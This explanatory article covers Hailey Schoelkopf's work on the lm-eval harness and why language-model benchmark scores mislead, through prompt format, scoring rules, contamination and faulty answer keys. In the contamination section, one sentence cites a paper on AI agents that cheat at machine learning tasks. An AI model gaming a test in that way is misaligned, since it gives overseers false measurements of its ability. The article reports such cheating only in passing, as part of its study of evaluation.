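# Hailey Schoelkopf on open science, shared evaluation tools and the reliability of benchmarks

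## Who is Hailey Schoelkopf, and how is a language model tested?

Hailey Schoelkopf is a machine learning researcher who works on testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2022 she joined EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research lab, where she co-led maintenance of the LM Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), open-source software that runs many tests on many models in the same way. Researchers mostly compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In talks, interviews and co-written papers, Schoelkopf has argued that benchmark scores are less reliable than they look, that the tests become less useful over time, and that the code used to produce a score should be open for others to run. She did much of this work with others, especially Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, and Lintang Sutawika, another lm-eval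 developer.

### Career and talks

According to her CV, Schoelkopf started at EleutherAI in September 2022, eight months before she finished a degree in computer science and mathematics at Yale. Earlier that year she had joined BigScience, an open research collaboration, where she worked on multilingual models and tried out prompts in different languages. Besides her work on testing at EleutherAI, she co-led Pythia, a suite of language models published together with snapshots from throughout their training. She ran that training herself, on up to 256 processors. She also worked on Llemma, a model for mathematics. On her website, she lists the engineering of large training runs among her interests and says she hopes to build "a science of capability testing".

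She made most of her public statements on testing within five months of 2024. In April she spoke on practical challenges in evaluation at ODSC East, a data science conference, and on 11 June she covered the subject in depth for Mastering LLMs, an online course and conference. Her talk on 22 June, Cohere For AI's *Lessons Learned on Effective and Reproducible Evaluation of LLMs* (2024), drew on two papers she had co-written, one about reproducible testing and the other about why a larger model's benchmark results are so hard to predict. On 22 July she and Sutawika taught a two-hour tutorial at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Princeton University (2024) advertised the last event, a panel on 29 August about testing agents, with the warning that "agent evaluation is a minefield". Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

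The latest news item on Schoelkopf's site is about that panel, and EleutherAI's *Staff* page did not list her in early December 2026. Most of her views on record therefore date from 2023 and 2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

### EleutherAI and the missing GPT-3 code

EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. In *Unlocking the Future of Open-Source AI*, the software company Outerbounds' write-up of an interview, Schoelkopf recalled that the group started by asking whether it could replicate one of OpenAI's GPT models. It published its own models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and later became a nonprofit. EleutherAI now says it works on open-source infrastructure, research into how models work internally, and safety methods for models that anyone can download.

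EleutherAI was building a rival to GPT-3 and needed to know how the two compared. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported results on a long list of benchmarks, but OpenAI never released the code that produced them, according to the Mozilla Foundation's (2023) profile of lm-eval. The code matters because GPT-3 was tested "few-shot", which means that the testers put a handful of solved examples into the prompt, added a new question, and checked the model's response. The wording of the prompt, the choice of examples and the rule for extracting an answer are therefore all part of the test, and a table of scores doesn't show them.

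So EleutherAI began rebuilding the tests in 2020, and BigScience later extended its work. The project was about two years old when Schoelkopf joined, and by 2023 the Mozilla Foundation was calling her the project's lead developer. Biderman told the foundation how much manual work it had taken to move between different groups' test programs, and said "this is insane that people put up with this." Schoelkopf described the project's purpose as a rule that readers should not trust a paper's results unless they can replicate them themselves.

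### The Key Problem

Suppose a test asks who wrote *Hamlet*. "Shakespeare", "It was William Shakespeare" and "the Bard of Avon" are all correct, but a program that checks for an exact match with one stored answer will accept only one of them. Sutawika and Schoelkopf (2024) start with this problem in *Challenges in LM Evaluation*, the slides of their ICML tutorial. People can express the same idea in many different sentences, and there is no perfect method for checking whether any given piece of writing is correct. A program that understood both the given answer and the stored one could compare them, but the best such programs are language models, which are what the test is meant to evaluate.

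This is the Key Problem, and most of the technical detail of testing consists of ways around it. Testers can use human graders, but that takes time and money, and Sutawika and Schoelkopf deny that human judgement is a gold standard, since graders differ in background knowledge, education and preconceptions about language. Many testers have a second language model grade the answers, though the two models may share blind spots. A third option is to design the test so that grading doesn't require judging what an answer means.

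### Three ways to measure a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The tutorial covers three ways to turn those probabilities into a score: perplexity, the log-likelihood of fixed answers, and free generation. It is limited to prompted tests and leaves out agents, tool use and models that look things up in a database.

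Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that somebody has already written. The tester runs the model over the text, takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, averages these, reverses the sign and exponentiates:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better. Sutawika and Schoelkopf count it as an advantage that perplexity can be measured on any text, without labelled questions, and that it changes smoothly as models grow. Perplexity suits base models, which have only been trained to predict text. It is less useful for instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests,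 and it does not measure what a model writes on its own.

Perplexity can also be misleading when two models split text into tokens differently, because it is based on the average log-probability per token. Suppose two models give a 1,000-byte text the same total log-probability, −500. If one splits the text into 200 tokens, its perplexity is exp(2.5), about 12.2. If the other splits it into 250, its perplexity is exp(2), about 7.4, which looks much better even though both gave the text the same probability. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, and both models then need about 0.72 bits per byte. lm-eval also reports bits per byte.

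Log-likelihood scoring brings in questions and answers. The tester fixes a set of candidate answers in advance and asks how probable the model finds each one. The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the question and of the answer so far:

log P(answer | question) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

The candidate with the highest sum counts as the model's choice. One of the tutorial's examples is "The cow jumped over", with four possible endings. The probabilities below are invented, but lm-eval would do the same arithmetic.

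| Ending | Probability of each token | Log-probabilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| the earth | the 0.9, earth 0.005 | −0.11, −5.30 | −5.40 |
| the hay | the 0.9, hay 0.02 | −0.11, −3.91 | −4.02 |
| the moon | the 0.9, moon 0.6 | −0.11, −0.51 | −0.62 |
| the galaxy | the 0.9, gal 0.002, axy 0.5 | −0.11, −6.21, −0.69 | −7.01 |

"The moon" has the highest sum, so the model scores the point. Nobody had to interpret a written answer. The question took four runs of the model, one per ending, because a single run over the question and an ending gives the probability of every token in that ending.

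The endings here are of similar length. When lengths differ, the sum favours short answers, since every extra token adds another negative number. A wrong answer of one token with a log-probability of −2.0 scores higher than a right answer of four tokens at −0.8 each, totalling −3.2. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives the right answer the higher score, −0.8 against −2.0. lm-eval can report accuracy both on the raw sums and after dividing them by the answer's length in bytes, and a question can be marked right under one measure and wrong under the other. The candidates may also be just the letters A to D, with the options listed in the prompt, which can change scores a lot.

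Sutawika and Schoelkopf list as advantages of the method that the model always selects an answer, that the test takes little compute, and that it stays close to what base models learned in training. Their objections are that it is artificially easy and that people do not use language models by offering them four options. I think the first objection is more serious for anyone who wants to know what a model would do. Imagine a model that puts nearly all its probability on "the fence", one part in a thousand on "the moon", and less on the other three endings. It would almost never write "the moon" if left to complete the sentence itself, but it gets full marks because the test compares only the four endings offered.

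Free generation is how most people use these models. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats, either always taking the most probable token or drawing at random among likely ones. The tester then has to find the answer in the output, typically with a rule that searches for the words "The answer is" and compares whatever follows with the stored solution. Sutawika and Schoelkopf call this the realistic setting, and it lets a model reason in writing before answering. But the tester faces the Key Problem again. A model that solves a sum correctly and ends with "which gives us 9" fails if the rule expects another phrase, so the score measures both knowledge and the ability to follow a format. Generation also takes much more computing, and the tester has to choose several settings, such as how much randomness to allow. For many commercial models, testers have little alternative,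 because the owners restrict access to the probabilities that the other methods need.

### How lm-eval works

lm-eval supports all of these measurements, and its central design decision is to keep tests and models apart. A task, in lm-eval's sense, holds everything about a test: where the questions are, how to turn each into a prompt, which kind of measurement to request, and how to turn the results into a score. The model side only has to accept text and return either text or probabilities. Writing separate code for 60 benchmarks and 20 models would take 1,200 programs. With the split it takes 80 components, and somebody with a new model writes one.

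A short configuration file is enough to define most tasks. The file for the easier half of ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, names the dataset, gives a template that prints the question followed by "Answer:", sets the full text of each option as a candidate answer, and selects average accuracy as the metric. Researchers can try a different prompt by editing a line or two, then share the file. The file also has a version number, so they can report which version of a task they used as well as which release of the software. lm-eval can also save the model's output and score for every question, so readers can look for mistakes later without rerunning the model.

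The maintainers still have to choose a default prompt, and they base it on common practice, which isn't necessarily the best practice. They follow the people who train large models where those people agree, then the benchmark's official code if it is unambiguous, and then the habits of people who mainly run tests. They say they put model trainers first because trainers are hard to influence, and because many don't let outsiders use their models in the form they reported on, so everyone else has to copy their procedure to get comparable numbers.

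The project is still active. According to the package's documentation, *lm-eval 0.4.12* (EleutherAI, 2026), it includes more than 60 academic benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks, and organisations including NVIDIA and Cohere use it internally. The package also runs the tests for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by the company Hugging Face. The release notes of 11 May 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026), list four new ways to connect models, one of which reaches more than 100 commercial providers, and new benchmarks, including one for texts of over 100,000 tokens. Schoelkopf is listed as the second author, but the author list carries over from one release to the next, so it doesn't show whether she still works on the software.

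The same notes list many fixes. The task for RACE, a reading test, had been leaving the body of the question out of the prompt. The task for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had been deleting bracketed text from the answers, which can ruin a formula. Scores from before and after such a fix do not measure quite the same thing, which is why the version numbers matter. Sutawika and colleagues also now block users from combining log-likelihood scoring with the mode in which models reason at length before they answer. This combination used to fail without warning.

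## Why can one model get different scores on the same benchmark?

Changing the format of a test can move a model's score by more than 20 points, even when the questions stay the same. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* by running five models on two benchmarks in lm-eval, with two formats for each.

### Two formats, five models

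Biderman and colleagues compared two methods on the Challenge part of ARC, the school science test. In the first, which GPT-3's developers had used for ARC, a cloze prompt shows only the question and "Answer:", and the full text of each possible answer is scored. In the second, the prompt lists the options beside the letters A to D, and the letters are scored. This is the usual method for their second benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. On MMLU, they compared it with a hybrid in which the prompt also lists the lettered options but their text is scored. Other groups had already published results with all of these formats. None of the prompts contained solved examples.

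| Model | ARC Challenge, cloze | ARC Challenge, MMLU-style | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, MMLU-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% on ARC Challenge with a cloze prompt, which hides the alternative answers, and 81.3% with a prompt that listed them as lettered options. The same change lowered Falcon-7B's score from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what it would get by guessing. Part of Mixtral's gain came from being able to rule out some of the listed options, but that doesn't explain Falcon's drop. When Biderman and colleagues read GPT-NeoX-20B's output, they found that it was failing to follow the lettered format, even though it scored well above chance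 on the same questions with the cloze prompt.

The gap was wider still on ARC Easy, where GPT-NeoX-20B got 72.4% with the cloze prompt and 26.5% with the letters. EleutherAI built this model and trained it on its own dataset, the Pile. If GPT-3's developers had made the lettered format standard, Biderman and colleagues argue, the lab could easily "have concluded that our dataset was garbage" and worked for months on the wrong problem. The example is hypothetical, and the lab would also have had perplexity, which doesn't depend on any answer format, but a score so close to chance could easily be mistaken for a sign that the model had learned no science.

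Biderman and colleagues also say that the choice of prompt changes how models rank, but their table is weak evidence for that. Mixtral, Mistral and Llama come first, second and third in every column. Only the bottom two models swap places, and they are less than a point apart when they do. The prompt does change the distance between models. Falcon-7B is 16.5 points behind Mixtral with one prompt and 55.4 behind with the other.

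Comparing scores from different prompts can reverse the ranking. Mistral-7B scores 72.4% with lettered options and Mixtral scores 56.7% with the cloze prompt, so the smaller model seems almost 16 points better, though it scores lower than Mixtral when both are given the same prompt. Readers of company reports risked making this mistake. Biderman and colleagues believe that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models used lettered options for ARC without saying so, because no other format the team tried gave scores in line with the published ones.

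### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explained that three groups had each written a different version of the test. The Berkeley team behind MMLU compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Stanford University's test program, HELM, required the model to produce the correct letter as its next token. The January 2023 version of lm-eval compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. Hugging Face ran all three versions on eight models, with five solved examples in each prompt.

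| Model | Berkeley original | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The ranking here changes with the version used. Falcon-40B comes first under lm-eval and third under the other two versions, while Falcon-7B comes fifth, sixth or last. lm-eval's version also produced a narrower spread of scores, with LLaMA-65B 15.5 points ahead of GPT-NeoX-20B, compared with 37.4 points in the original.

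The Berkeley and HELM scores never differ by more than 2.4 points, even though HELM marks an answer wrong if the model would have written something other than a letter. So once models had seen five solved examples, limiting them to four letters mattered much less than whether the tester scored the letter alone or included the answer's text. The three prompts weren't quite identical (lm-eval's left out the opening line that names the subject), so the wording may have contributed. But Biderman and colleagues saw the same pattern when they kept the MMLU prompt fixed and changed only the text they scored. Their strong models did better with letters, and their weak ones did slightly worse.

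A perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, tested with lm-eval, would have scored about 15 points lower on MMLU than Meta published, and whoever trained it would probably have looked for a fault in the training. lm-eval's contributors later rewrote its MMLU task to match the original implementation.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested for such effects in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. Changing the order of the answer options or the method of selecting an answer moved models by up to eight places in a ranking on tests like MMLU.

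Companies that report their own scores can also choose the method that suits their model. Google announced a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, using a method in which the model reasons in writing before answering, and compared it with the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on the ordinary five-example test. On that ordinary test, Gemini Ultra got 83.7%, according to Mai and Liang in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, which put it behind GPT-4.

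Mai and Liang then ran 25 models themselves with standardized prompts. For 18 of them, the result was within two points of the developer's figure. For the other seven, six of which were closed commercial models, it was lower, by as much as 5.0 points for Claude 2.1. Flattering test methods may not explain all of these gaps, because the standard test may have suited some models badly. Anthropic's software rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2, and Claude 3 answered in whole sentences until Mai and Liang told it to give only a letter. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* describes the same problem for open models, which lose points when testers use a format that doesn't match their training.

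### Length and averages

Researchers don't always report whether they divided log-likelihoods by answer length, and the choice can change which answer counts as the model's. Suppose one answer has 8 characters and a log-likelihood of −4.0, and another has 20 characters and a log-likelihood of −6.0. The first answer wins on the raw totals, but dividing by the number of characters gives −0.50 for the first and −0.30 for the second, so the second wins.

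A third rule asks how much the question raises the probability of an answer:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | no question)

This corrects for phrases that are common regardless of the question. Suppose the two answers above have log-likelihoods of −9.0 and −10.0 when the prompt is just "Answer:". Adding the question raises the first by 5.0 and the second by 4.0, so the first is chosen again. GPT-3's developers used raw totals on some tasks, totals per token on others, and this third rule on a few.

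A model's MMLU score depends partly on how the tester averages the marks. MMLU's subjects differ in size, so the average over questions differs from the average over subjects. If a model gets 45% of 1,500 law questions and 85% of 100 marketing questions right, it has answered 760 of 1,600 questions correctly, or 47.5%, but the average of its two subject scores is 65%. With MMLU's 57 subjects the difference is smaller, though Biderman and colleagues still put it at several percentage points. MMLU's official code averages over questions. Researchers often don't report which average they used, so readers have to work it out from the subject scores, if the paper includes them.

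Perplexity also depends on a hidden setting, the way testers split up the text. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so testers cut long documents into chunks. The first words of each chunk are hard to predict because the model can't see what came before them. Longer chunks leave fewer words in this position, so a model that can read longer chunks gets a better score, even if it predicts no better given the same context. Overlapping the chunks reduces this effect but takes more computing, and lm-eval uses chunks that don't overlap.

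### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even with every setting fixed, a benchmark is only a sample of the questions that somebody might have asked. GPT-NeoX-20B's 38.0% on ARC Challenge comes from 1,172 questions. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error from sampling, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.38 × 0.62 / 1,172) ≈ 0.0142

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±2.78 points, the figure in the paper. Biderman and colleagues got theirs by bootstrapping, in which a program draws many new sets of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average score varies. lm-eval reports a standard error by default.

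The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. MMLU has about twelve times as many questions as ARC Challenge, and its intervals in the experiment were ±0.7 to ±0.8 points. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems, so a model that solves half of them has an interval of nearly ±8 points, which is larger than the gains many papers report. Biderman and colleagues warn that the problem is growing, because harder tests tend to have fewer questions, since only experts can write them.

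These intervals don't cover the choice of prompt. Mixtral's cloze score on ARC Challenge was 56.7% ± 2.84, and its lettered score was almost 25 points higher. Readers who assume an error bar covers every source of variation may trust a score too much.

It doesn't cover randomness in the model's answers either. Log-likelihood scoring involves no random draws, so a second run gives the same result. But when a model writes freely, testers often allow some randomness, so results can vary between runs. To show the effect, Biderman and colleagues reproduced results by the researcher Kamilė Lukošiūtė on the science test GPQA. They plotted OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by their scores in a single run, then with 95% intervals from ten runs. The two plots lead to very different conclusions about which models are better.

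Rerunning a model on the same questions doesn't show how much its score would change on new ones. On a 200-question test, a model that always gets the same 100 right scores 50% every time. Ten runs would make that score look perfectly precise, but a new set of 200 questions could easily give 45% or 55%. The tester would need more questions, rather than more runs, to reduce that uncertainty. If a second model has an even chance of getting each question right, its single runs would mostly score between 43% and 57%, and averaging ten of them would cut the margin from about ±7 points to about ±2.

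### Are newer models less sensitive to wording?

The five models in the prompt experiment date from 2022 and 2023 and were far less capable than today's models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still calls prompt sensitivity well documented, and reviews a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking. It also reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, but that model came out in 2023, so the gap is weak evidence about current models.

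Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models and broke down each model's preference for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. In one example, a model had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt made it switch from the right answer, dogs, to a wrong one, and the combined contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" dropped from 0.52 to −0.06. To measure prompt sensitivity, they divided the change in each important contribution between two prompts by its average size under those prompts, then averaged the results over combinations, questions and pairs of prompts.

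By this measure, larger models and models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive, and solved examples in the prompt also reduce sensitivity. The EleutherAI experiment used base models and no solved examples, so small changes of wording should cause less trouble when a large chat model is tested with examples. Qin and colleagues also found that most of the important contributions changed a lot even when the model's answer stayed the same. This is a reason to distrust explanations of why a model got a question right, but it wouldn't affect the benchmark score, which depends only on the answer.

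In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that much of the variation in scores came from the scoring method. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer freely and a second language model judged whether it was correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Rankings of the four open models on ARC Challenge also became more consistent. The average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. A different judge gave nearly the same results, and human graders mostly agreed with the judge.

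A language-model judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent formulas, and the rankings were about as stable as with the judge. But better scoring doesn't remove the problem everywhere. On GPQA's hardest subset, the correlation among the same four models reached only 0.50 with the judge. Human graders checked 50 of those questions and found that Gemma-2 was either right on all twelve templates or wrong on all twelve for just 52% of them, compared with 86% on ARC Challenge. Wording seems to matter most where a model is unsure of the answer, and new benchmarks consist largely of such questions.

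Biderman and colleagues wrote that language models "are not robust". Hua and colleagues' results weaken that claim about recent models, but add support to the view that a score depends on how it was produced. Gemma-2's score changed by 65 points under log-likelihood scoring, which is one of the main methods in lm-eval.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

For agents, the software that connects the model to the test, also called a harness, now has the larger effect on scores. ARC-AGI-3, which is unrelated to the school science test, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules by playing, and it scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more moves than a human baseline. Each game takes many steps, so the score depends partly on what the model can remember from one step to the next.

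ARC Prize runs models on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The second uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and to condense long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the second, at about $19,000. When the testers raised the reasoning effort from medium to maximum, the score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% in the standard setup but stayed above 98% throughout in the second setup.

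OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure in its opening. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, had scored 7.78% in the standard setup, so most of the rise to 62.7% came from a better model. The harness accounts for the remaining 37 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in crediting only the harness.

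OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to the model. Some of the gain came because Zeng and colleagues reran, with more reasoning, any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score.

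The gap was still there in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The adapted setup is closer to what a customer can get from Astra, but the standard one is the fairer way to compare it with Fable, which leads there by almost nine points. Putting Astra's 100% next to Fable's 79% reverses the order and repeats the mistake of comparing a lettered score with a cloze one.

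## What do contamination and saturation do to a benchmark?

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Benchmark writers usually assume that models have not seen the questions, but Sutawika and Schoelkopf explain in their tutorial that this assumption often fails because many of the questions come from the internet, and developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them.

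### Leaked questions and task contamination

Developers commonly delete training text that shares long runs of words with a test question. This filter misses leaks that aren't word for word. In one arithmetic problem, James sends a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the answer is the number of pages he writes in a year. A web page about Maria, who posts three pages to each of her two sisters every Monday and Friday, has the same answer but would get past the filter. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that cheat at machine learning tasks, says that leaks also come through datasets that other people have derived from a benchmark.

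Sutawika and Schoelkopf call contamination "very difficult to detect and prove", but developers can at least search their own training data for it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders usually can't run such a search, because most developers don't release their training data.

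The tutorial also covers "task contamination", in which a model practises the type of task in a test without seeing the test questions. Its example is OLMo 1.7-7B, an open model from the nonprofit institute Ai2. According to Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), the model scored 52 on MMLU, 24 points more than the earlier version. The earlier score was therefore about 28, close to the 25 expected from guessing. Ai2 credited better data, a new two-stage training procedure and changes to the model's design. VentureBeat reported that the second stage included all the available data from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers.

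Sutawika and Schoelkopf say that training on such data violates the test's assumptions but isn't cheating. A model that has practised answering exam questions can gain points on MMLU without learning any more law or medicine. This effect may be large, since GPT-NeoX-20B did badly on science questions only when it had to choose a letter. But it's unclear how much of the 24-point gain came from the instruction data, because Ai2 changed several things at once.

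### GSM1k, a new version of an old test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. If models have memorised it, they should do worse on new problems of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned such a set, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from language models. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after this check, a quality audit and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

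GSM8K and the new problem set seem about equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 of the new ones. When asked to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

Sutawika and Schoelkopf told their audience that most of the models did worse on the new problems in GSM1k. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, and models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models showed little or no drop. A score of 70% on 1,205 questions has a margin of error of about ±2.6 points, so a small drop in one model is weak evidence of overfitting, but a drop across a whole family is stronger evidence. Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more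 than half of the new problems.

Memorised questions explain only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which tends to be higher for text the model has seen. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop in accuracy was a fairly weak 0.36. Llemma, the mathematics model that Schoelkopf worked on, assigned the text a high probability but did almost as well on the new problems. Its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, so a small leak doesn't necessarily inflate a score. Another model had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it, and a search for leaked questions would not detect either practice.

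### How much does a leak raise a score?

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by planting test questions in a model's training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text of small models. They repeated some questions up to 144 times and left out 10,000 others.

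| Parameters in the model | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 32 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the 774-million-parameter model's score by almost 16 points. The models in this experiment trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the developers of the Chinchilla model. Most recent models train on much more text for their size, and Llama 3 70B had over ten times the Chinchilla amount. When Bordt and colleagues gave their smallest model 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies no longer made a detectable difference. Even 144 copies planted early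 in training had no lasting effect after enough fresh text. In a larger test, they planted four copies of questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

A few stray copies of test questions in a very large training run are therefore less harmful than many people feared. But the models forgot them because they later trained on a lot of new text. Developers who add test questions during fine-tuning, the last stage of training, leave less time for forgetting. Even 13% of a 17-point gain is about two points, enough to reorder models with close scores.

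The evidence on free generation is newer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, put copies of the whole MATH test set, 5,000 problems with solutions, in the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to about zero, so the models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics they could apply to other problems.

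The contrast with the multiple-choice results makes sense, because a faint memory can decide a choice between four options, while a model that writes from memory has to reproduce the solution token after token. If it had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. Real models become more confident as they go along, but longer solutions are still harder to reproduce. With 316 copies in training, letting the largest model choose its tokens more randomly cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on solutions of 400. Testers could use such a drop as a warning sign of memorisation.

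Training on a single copy of the test didn't help the models solve its problems, but it let almost all of them predict its text better than an uncontaminated model was estimated to do even with unlimited computing. That estimate comes from extending a curve fitted to very small models, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Their uncontaminated models could hardly solve any MATH problems, so the experiment can't show what happens when a capable model has partly memorized a solution.

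### Wrong answer keys near the ceiling

Some benchmarks mark right answers as wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In Virology, 57% of the questions checked had errors, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't included, and the key for a logic question lists one formula as correct but counts an equivalent one as wrong.

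Sutawika and Schoelkopf warn that such errors matter more as a benchmark saturates. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 65 of which have a wrong answer key, and two models are marked wrong on all 65. The weaker model also misses 500 of the other 935 questions, so it scores 43.5%, and wrong keys account for 12% of its recorded mistakes. The stronger model misses only 20 of the 935, so it scores 91.5%, and wrong keys account for 76%. A model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5%, less than the 100% scored by a model that had memorised the key.

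Gema and colleagues found possible signs of such memorisation. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. The researchers also report that fixing the errors changes rankings. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first once they removed the faulty questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 43 questions remained and a single one separates first place from fifth. The rise in Llama's score, from 57% to 93%, is much stronger evidence that the errors made the test understate the model's ability.

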